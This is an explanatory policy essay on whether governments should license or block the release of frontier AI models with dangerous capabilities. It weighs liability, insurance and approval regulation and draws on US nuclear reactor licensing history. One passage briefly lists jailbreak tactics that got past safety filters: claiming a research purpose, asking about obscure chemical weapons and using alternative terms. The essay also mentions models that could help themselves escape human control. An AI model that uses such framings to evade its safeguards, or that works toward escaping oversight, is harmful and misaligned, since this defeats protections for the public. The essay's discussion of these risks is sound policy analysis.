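# Should the law bar developers from releasing AI with dangerous capabilities? Company discretion, government approval and the lessons of nuclear regulation

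## The question and the terms it uses

An AI model that can read the code of a web browser or an operating system and find flaws that would let an intruder take over the machine could help the firms that maintain the software repair them. Criminals and hostile governments could also use it to break in. The company that built the model usually still decides whether to release it, to whom and on what conditions. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether a government regulator should decide instead, and how it could stop the harmful uses without losing the good ones.

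Companies already face decisions of this sort. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. If attackers had made the discovery first, they would have had that time instead.

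### Dual-use skills and dangerous capabilities

A skill is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, the ability to work out which step of a procedure is killing cell cultures helps both a vaccine researcher and a person trying to grow a virus as a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also describes how researchers made trivial changes to a chemistry tool built to make molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic instead.

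Useful and dangerous capabilities are even harder to separate in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the announcement of a program to secure critical software, attributes the cybersecurity strength of one of the company's models to its general coding skill, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its weak points. If that is right, the dangerous capability is not a separate part that a developer could leave out.

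A dangerous capability is a skill that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through biology or cyberattack, or that could help the model itself escape human control. Many dual-use skills fall outside this definition. Writing persuasive letters, for example, is useful to both charities and swindlers, but nobody proposes to license a model because it can do so. The definition depends heavily on how much help counts as material. In the safety policy discussed below, Anthropic sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It is often uncertain whether a model crosses such a threshold, because an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much those obstacles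 still protect the public.

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Because the best models keep improving, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now, although it can still do everything it could do then.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. Some are sets of written questions. Others are experiments in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet. Because it would be dangerous to have volunteers produce a pathogen, researchers often substitute a similar but harmless procedure, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and use the results to infer how much the model would help with the dangerous task.

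A developer that finds a dangerous capability, or cannot rule one out, may add safeguards, which are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of users who look like attackers. Several companies added such safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons. They had no proof that the models would, and any rule about release has to say what should happen in such cases.

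The model still has the skill when a safeguard is in place. A jailbreak is a way to get help that the safeguard is meant to refuse. The methods can be quite simple. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate research purpose, asking about lesser-known chemical weapons or using alternative terms. They judge that jailbreaking has become harder over time but still sometimes works.

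### Forms of release

Release means making a model available outside the company, which can be done in several ways. A company can offer the model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. If the company checks each user's identity and purpose, this is called vetted access. It can also let the public use the model through its own servers, which receive users' requests and return the answers. Or it can publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

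A company that serves a model from its own computers can stop serving it. Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Withdrawal blocks new requests, but an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw still knows about it. The company can also leave the model available and tighten a filter for all users at once.

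Nothing comparable is possible with published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Websites that host the files can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can post it again. The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model, and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Retraining on ordinary data may also weaken the safeguards unintentionally.

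Open weights have benefits too, and are not mainly a hazard. Researchers can inspect such models, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to anyone, and small developers can adapt them to languages that the large companies neglect. Defenders can run them on their own systems to look for flaws. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, add that the largest of these models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced groups. This eases the concern about lone amateurs more than the concern about states.

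This scheme leaves out two cases. First, thieves can steal the weights of a closed model, which has much the same effect as publishing them, though the developer didn't choose it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers. Second, a company can misuse or lose control of a model it never releases. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company would be a better checkpoint than release.

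### Who decides by default

Unless a law says otherwise, the company that develops an AI model decides whether to release it. Most leading developers make this decision under a safety framework that they wrote themselves, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In it, the company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it plans to apply when a model reaches each level of capability. The company also states who on its staff judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and what it will tell the public about the result.

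Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is a fairly detailed example of company discretion. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors. If the case for deployment rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risk, the board and the trust must approve it. Outside experts review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, but they cannot veto a release.

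Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and has changed it substantially. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, recounts that the first version included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since.

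The company's reason for the change is worth considering. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the public may end up no safer. Anthropic also kept a narrower promise to delay if it clearly leads the field with a model capable enough to automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. Still, Anthropic in effect admitted that voluntary promises don't hold up under competition, which is roughly what supporters of regulation had been arguing. Anthropic itself holds that companies should not be the only judges of whether their systems are safe.

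### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to allow a model's release can err by allowing one that then helps somebody do great damage, or by blocking one that would have done more good than harm.

Different people tend to notice a disastrous release and a mistaken block. A disastrous release has victims, and investigators, journalists and legislators then want to know who allowed it. The public sees little of the harm from a mistaken block. If thieves steal a hospital's records through a flaw that a blocked model would have found, neither the patients nor the hospital will ever connect the theft to the block. The people who notice are the developer, which loses sales, and the security engineers and biologists who wanted to use the model. They are few, and some of them have money at stake, so others may discount what they report.

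Officials will therefore probably lean toward blocking releases, and companies toward making them. Toner, in the same exchange with Axios, pointed to the "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast" and warned that there would be pressure to complete any required pre-release test or approval quickly. These are only tendencies, since a company whose model was used in an attack would suffer for it, and officials regularly hear from industries that want faster decisions.

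The errors also differ in how easy they are to correct. A government that blocks a model in March can allow its release in June, though people will have lost three months of its benefits and attackers may have exploited unrepaired flaws in the meantime. A company can end a mistaken release on its own servers within hours, but it can never undo a mistaken release of weights, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower warning thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

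But blocking a release achieves little if an equally capable model is already available for download. Some analysts therefore count only the marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues find this reasonable but warn that many releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can together add a large one. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may not have it until the harm has occurred.

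### Four legal positions

A legislature has roughly four options. The first is to pass no special law, which leaves the company to decide what to release under the same general law as any other business. That law includes liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, which can also be combined with any of the stricter options.

The law can impose a duty to disclose, which requires a company to publish its safety framework or test results, and perhaps to report serious incidents, but lets the company decide whether to release. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as laws that require this kind of transparency. It supports them but holds that transparency alone is not enough for the most serious risks.

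The law can give an authority blocking power. This is the legal power to stop or reverse a particular release without requiring permission for every one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something close to this in June 2026, with mandatory testing and audits to supply the evidence. The law can instead require a regulator's approval before any covered model is released, which is called approval regulation or licensing.

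The last two sound alike but differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If an agency fails to act because it is short of staff or unsure what the tests mean, the company can release the model under blocking power but not under approval regulation. The burden of proof also differs. Under blocking power the government has to find grounds for stopping a release, while under approval regulation the company has to satisfy the government that release is acceptable. A legislature that chooses between them is also choosing whether it would rather risk letting out a dangerous model or holding back an acceptable one. A power to reverse a release is of very little use for open-weight models, so an authority with blocking power would need to hear of the release beforehand and have time to act.

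Nuclear power is the usual comparison for AI regulation. The technology is dual-use because the enrichment process that makes reactor fuel can, if carried further, make material for a bomb. The United States chose approval regulation, under which nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a federal license. Critics blame the way regulators ran that system, especially in the 1970s, for raising costs until utilities stopped ordering reactors, and they expect AI licensing to have a similar effect. Those who favor strict control point out that the spread of civilian nuclear technology raised fears that more states would acquire weapons. This history is harder for either side to apply to AI because a reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them like any other file.

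## Approval before release or liability afterwards

The law can require a regulator's permission before a company releases a dangerous product, or make the company pay for any harm afterwards. The prospect of liability also gives the company a reason to prevent harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), identifies four considerations that decide which method suits an activity: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run.

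### Shavell's considerations and the frontier developer

Liability works well for activities that the company understands better than any official does, because the company can then weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. A frontier developer has the model, the training records and the people who built it, and a regulator starts with none of these. But the developer's advantage is smaller than, say, a chemical manufacturer's, because developers mostly discover dangerous capabilities by testing for them, and outside testers with the same access could learn much the same. How much a model would help someone make a weapon also depends on what currently prevents people from making one, and governments have intelligence about this that companies lack.

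The second consideration, ability to pay, counts heavily against liability. A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could cause a $500 billion disaster, and some precaution would cut the probability by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society but only $200 million to the developer, so the developer won't spend more than that on it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Weil adds, in the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

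Not every developer is in this position. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion claim, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Commercial insurers might cover roughly $20 billion at most for one company. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived such a claim by raising more money from investors, but many startups could not. These judgments rest on company finances in 2025, and some of the startups have grown a great deal since. A $500 billion claim could threaten even the largest companies.

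Shavell's third consideration is whether the company would face a suit at all. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not know which model it was. The developer's records may show what happened if the model ran on its own servers, but there may be no record if the criminal downloaded the weights. Even a victim who can identify the model has to show that its help made a difference, and the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that current US law also generally requires the victim to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

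Liability costs less to administer than regulation. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine a company's precautions only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to examine them even if no harm ever occurs. The saving is large when the rules cover millions of drivers, but rather small for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. Examiners' salaries would also be small compared with the cost of holding back a useful model, which Shavell may not count as an administrative cost.

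For ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy, the considerations favor liability. For catastrophes, developers' inability to pay for the damage and the difficulty of suing them seem to outweigh the other considerations, and Shavell found that societies tend to regulate activities of this kind directly. This supports acting before harm occurs, but safety standards and inspections can do that without making a company wait for permission. The case for licensing also depends on a mistaken release being hard to reverse, as it is when a model's weights are published.

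### Making liability reach catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks legislators and courts could repair liability instead of giving up on it. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm done by its model even if the developer had been careful, as the owner of a pet tiger does. To deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for, his paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay more than the victim's loss, through punitive damages, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

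Suppose a certain kind of failure produces a thousand minor incidents for every $500 billion disaster. If courts add $500 million to the damages in each minor incident, developers will on average have paid the full cost of the disaster before it happens. The extra damages are meant to make developers reduce how often the failure occurs, which is the only way to avoid paying them. Weil would allow them only to the extent that precautions against the minor harm would also have reduced the risk of the disaster.

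The scheme depends on minor incidents occurring. Weil concedes that if a large disaster is unlikely to follow smaller and more frequent ones, the prospect of liability probably won't deter it enough. The scheme might work fairly well for cyberattacks, which come in all sizes, but an engineered pandemic may happen without smaller incidents before it. A court would also have to estimate how close a minor incident came to a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. Even so, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of three other scholars that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. By early 2026, Weil had combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice of a talk at Harvard (2026).

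Nuclear power offers a precedent for the insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a nuclear plant's owners could owe the public after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, this helped encourage private investment in the industry. Owners now buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's commercial reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the private cover and the contributions together come to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and a 5% surcharge can take the total above $16 billion.

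Because owners pay this second layer wherever the accident happens, each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. But owners are not liable for harm above the cap, which falls on victims or taxpayers. Heyes (2002) objected to this protection in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* because private investors choose well only if they face the full consequences of their actions. The Act left licensing in place, so it is a precedent for adding liability to approval, but it provides little evidence of how well liability would work alone.

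*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Every frontier developer would have to carry insurance. Victims could claim only from the developer, which would limit litigation and insurers' total exposure. A cap on liability would keep premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it much beyond about $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

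Trout expects the insurers to do some of a regulator's work. Without a long record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, they would need to inspect developers and model how things could go wrong. The risk is also so large that they would have to pool their money. With no competitors to undercut them, they could afford to pay for safety research and insist on precautions. Trout points to the nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which once led to the firing of the utility's chief executive.

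This approach has gaps. The $200 billion in the 2024 paper is ten times the limit Trout gave for commercial insurance a year later, so the government would have to cover much of the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes. A model's part in an attack may consist of a few useful answers spread over several weeks, which are harder to define as an incident than a reactor accident with a clear place and date. And if the law requires developers to carry insurance, an insurer that refuses to cover one has something close to a regulator's veto, without the duty to explain its decision publicly. Trout, who now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

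### What a delay has to achieve

Some arithmetic helps to show what a supporter or an opponent of approval has to believe. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that a new model is worth $2 billion a month to society and that a review delays it by three months, at a cost of $6 billion. Suppose also that the model might help cause a $500 billion catastrophe. The delay pays for itself only if

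reduction in probability × $500 billion ≥ $6 billion,

which means that it has to make the catastrophe at least 1.2 percentage points less likely.

That is a demanding requirement. Someone who puts the whole risk from the model at 0.5% has to reject the delay, however good the regulator is, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. But if the catastrophe is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points is enough. A regulator that holds a model back for three months has mostly postponed the danger, unless software firms have used the time to repair flaws or the developer has strengthened its safeguards.

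The answer changes if the company releases the model and withholds only the dangerous function. If that function accounts for 5% of the model's value, withholding it for three months costs $300 million, and the break-even reduction in risk falls to 0.06 percentage points. Safeguards are imperfect, and the function may be hard to isolate. But if withholding it removes at least half as much risk as a full delay would, it does so at a twentieth of the cost.

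If another company releases the same capability anyway, a delay removes less risk because attackers can use that company's model instead. The delay also costs society less, since ordinary users can switch too, although the delayed company still loses the sales. If equal shares of the risk and benefit moved to the rival, the delay's cost and the risk it removes would shrink together, leaving the break-even point unchanged. However, attackers probably search harder for a substitute than ordinary customers do. Suppose that nine-tenths of the risk moves but only half of the benefit. The delay now costs $3 billion and removes a tenth of the risk it would have removed without the rival. To be worthwhile, it would need to be a delay that cut the risk by at least 6 points if there were no rival. If everything moves, the delay achieves nothing, and if the rival's safeguards are worse, it can do harm.

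A regulator also has to review harmless models to find the dangerous one. If it delays twenty models for three months each, and only one of them could cause the catastrophe, the delays cost $120 billion, and review has to reduce that model's chance of causing the catastrophe by 24 percentage points to justify them. Approval therefore looks much better if it covers few models and clears most of them quickly.

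### Why companies should not decide alone

In the example, the company loses revenue from the delay, while strangers would bear most of the $500 billion. Even well-meaning managers will tend to give too little weight to harm that falls on other people. Competition makes this worse. Trout concluded in 2025, with some surprise, that the race for market share distorts developers' choices at least as much as their inability to pay does. Work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. A rule that binds all developers lets a careful company wait without losing the market to a careless one. Anthropic found it lacked that protection when it dropped its promise to pause.

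One reason for public institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable is that the people a catastrophe would hurt can remove a government but have no vote in a company. This doesn't make officials any better at interpreting test results, but a legislature could set the standard and leave the testing to others.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a power to block AI releases, basing his case on timing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when companies could foresee serious risks but not what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up nearly all the compliance effort. Disclosure would meanwhile produce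 the evidence for a better law.

Amodei believes that evidence now exists, chiefly in Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software. He compares the power he wants the government to have to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of aircraft. His argument is strongest for cyberattacks. He writes only that serious risks from biology and loss of control may follow, so a critic could accept his reasoning and still say it is too early for binding rules on those dangers. Amodei also leads a large developer that could bear the cost of compliance more easily than a new competitor could, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but doesn't refute it.

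### Permission, politics and resilience

Amodei himself raises an old objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek: regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. In the example above, an official would have to estimate the value of a model nobody has used yet and a probability nobody can measure. But the company has to estimate the same probability, and it has a stake in the answer. Independent testing would give both of them more technical knowledge about the model, but it does little to help the official predict what people would do with it. This may be the more serious problem, because many uses appear only after release.

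Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions become political ones. He wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* in May 2026, after a White House adviser had raised the idea that companies should have to prove new models safe before release. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US Department of War, and Castro asks readers to imagine how it would have gone if the government could easily have held up all of the company's new models. He argues that companies would learn to compete for official favor.

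Amodei accepts that this danger exists. He would confine the power to four listed risks and require protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. It is uncertain whether legal limits would restrain an administration that wanted to punish a company. A court can overturn an abusive order, but a developer whose model will be outdated in a few months may not be able to wait for the ruling.

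The two also draw opposite lessons from aviation. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, which would be absurd for software that companies replace every few months. Amodei borrows the FAA's principle that someone other than the manufacturer should check the product, but presumably does not want its timetable. Castro prefers voluntary testing in partnership with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and more funding for the center. But under a voluntary system, a developer can leave the partnership or release its model despite a bad test result.

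Castro also doubts that a bar on American companies would keep the capability from attackers, since foreign developers will publish comparable models. Castro would rather fix the insecure software. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this approach into a general alternative to a bar. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defenses and describe resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected of them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do.

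Kapoor and Narayanan made the fuller case for resilience in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that restricting releases depends on a single barrier, which one technical advance that makes models cheaper to train could break, while resilience relies on many separate defenses. Their main example is software security, where automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download those tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best and can run the tools on them first. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

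A supporter of approval can answer that hospitals and power grids take years to secure, and that the precedent from software may not carry over to biology, where Amodei suggests attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the balance in computer security was at times completely upset, that schools and hospitals are at real risk now, and that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. They also admit that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

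The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. If a delay gives defenders only a few months, its value depends on how they use that time, so requiring approval without investing in resilience would achieve little. Investing in resilience without any delay leaves the least prepared institutions exposed while they catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan still make a strong point that once comparable models are available for download, a government that wants to keep the capability scarce has to restrict those as well, and then perhaps the research behind them. They ask supporters of restriction to specify where they would stop.

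### Models, uses or companies

Any such law must also specify whom or what it covers. It can regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, without regulating the underlying model. This suits harms that arise in one setting, but someone who wants to use AI to make a weapon will not register that use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that rules on use can burden thousands of ordinary businesses and discourage them from adopting the technology.

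A law can instead cover models above a compute threshold, a cut-off in the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Amodei's proposal also relies on a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such thresholds a poor measure of danger. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved at mathematics and programming by using more computation after training to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

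Even counting the operations used in training is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed and had to restart. States could answer differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also comes to cover models that are far behind the frontier.

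Their alternative is to regulate the company. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, and cover all its frontier work, including small models, internal use and protection against theft by its own staff. They estimate that five to ten American companies would qualify. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole because its products change too fast to write a rule for each.

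The proposal would have covered o1-mini, and it would also cover models that a company never releases. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model at low cost, or an outsider who retrained a downloaded model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties on the covered companies should be. A law could use their test to choose the companies, then require either approval for each model or only disclosure.

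## US reactor licensing in the 1970s and the rise in costs

The cost of American reactors rose sharply under federal licensing. Yankee Rowe, a small reactor in Massachusetts, cost about $39 million. Its owners applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating license by 1960, and nobody protested. The owners of Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied in 1973, waited until 1990 for their operating license, and spent more than $6 billion. Seabrook cost over 150 times as much as Yankee Rowe for less than seven times the capacity, though general inflation accounts for part of the difference. Walker and Wellock (2010) contrast the two plants in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, to show how much changed in a generation. Both plants went through the same two-step procedure, so blaming regulation for the increase requires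 explaining what changed within that procedure.

### Two licenses from one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing. A utility first needed a construction permit. The AEC's staff studied the proposed site and the safety analysis, a committee of outside experts reviewed them independently, and a licensing board held a public hearing. After building the plant, the utility had to apply for a license to load fuel and operate it, and opponents could ask for another hearing.

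The AEC could grant a construction permit before a plant's design was finished, as long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It left many safety questions to be settled during construction. Officials knew this was debatable, but the technology was changing quickly and they did not want to hold it up. This made it easy to start building a plant, but the regulator could still demand changes after the owner had spent much of the money.

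The AEC also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Walker and Wellock judge that promotion and regulation proved incompatible within one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's trust on safety because it favored promotion.

Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them at least four times larger than any the industry had run. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months over the same period. Utilities complained bitterly about these early delays, which came largely from a shortage of qualified reviewers and from hard questions about designs nobody had tried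 at that size.

### Why the rules tightened

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. Experts were confident that in small plants the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. By 1967 they no longer believed this about the large new plants, so public safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

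In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers simulated a broken pipe in a model reactor with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result surprised the researchers. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and quickly issued interim rules in June 1971. When the results became known, critics called for a halt to licensing. The AEC held hearings that took up 135 days, during which its own experts disagreed in public.

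The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss most environmental questions at a hearing only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act." The AEC chose not to appeal and rewrote its procedures. Because courts could enforce the duty Congress had set, an agency friendlier to industry could not have avoided it for long.

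In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Two months later, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It showed that a single fault could knock out both a safety system and its backups.

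In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licenses and did not grant another at full power until August 1980. It also wrote new requirements for training, control rooms and evacuation plans, many of which applied to plants already running or under construction.

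### How a new rule raised the cost of an unfinished plant

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, the physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) blamed most of the rise in costs on "regulatory ratcheting". He argued that public alarm led regulators to add requirements, but nothing led them to remove old ones. He estimated that this had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

A plant became more expensive when the regulator issued a requirement during construction, such as more distance between electrical cables. Engineers had to redesign that part of the plant and check the effect on everything near it. Workers then tore out and rebuilt what they had finished, while other crews waited. This delayed the plant's opening, and the utility kept paying interest on the money it had borrowed while the plant earned nothing.

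The added interest can exceed the cost of the extra work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant requires $1 billion of work, spread evenly over six years, and that the utility borrows at 10%. The plant will have cost about $1.29 billion by the time it opens. If new requirements add 30% to the work and stretch construction to twelve years, the total rises to $2.32 billion, and more than two-thirds of the increase is interest. At an interest rate of 5%, the same changes would raise the total from $1.13 billion to only $1.72 billion. Late rule changes add more to the total when interest rates are high, which is one reason nobody can say exactly how much of the rise in costs each caused.

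The number of AEC guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a review of the cost evidence. Many of the guides applied to plants already under construction. The Regulatory Assistance Project (2008), a group that advises utility regulators, counts only two plants that licensing hearings delayed, Shoreham and Seabrook, because construction elsewhere continued during them. It also points out that the licensing process of the 1960s and 1970s produced about 230 construction permits and never rejected an application. If that is right, US licensing raised costs mainly because regulators could change the terms after approval, and their power to refuse approval had little effect.

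Critics also blame the regulator's incentives. According to a passage quoted by the economist John Cochrane (2021), the NRC gets no credit for approving plants but takes the blame for any problem, and it charges applicants close to $300 an hour for its reviews. The point about blame applies well to the 1970s, but the point about fees applies much less because taxpayers still paid for most of the agency's work then.

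### Doses as low as reasonably achievable

The AEC limited the radiation dose that a plant's neighbors could receive to 0.5 rem a year. Most plants stayed far below the limit. In 1968 they typically released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity in water and less than 1% in gases. A second rule required owners to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable," even if they were already far below the limit.

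This rule took shape during a public argument. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that if every American received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought this far too high, partly because it assumed that everyone was exposed as if they lived at the fence of a nuclear plant. The AEC nevertheless proposed design objectives in 1971 that in effect cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. It hoped to reassure the public, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the objectives.

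The rule is based on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, an essay hostile to this assumption, traces it to the geneticist Hermann Muller, who said in his 1946 Nobel lecture that there was no threshold dose. If he was right, every further reduction prevents some harm, and the word "reasonably" is the only limit on what an owner must do. Critics reply that what counts as reasonable depends on what the industry can afford. They argue that if engineers make reactors cheaper to build, the regulator can ask for more safety measures until nuclear power costs as much as its competitors. Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, argues that an industry needs fixed and transparent rules to make progress, and that a rule of this kind is neither.

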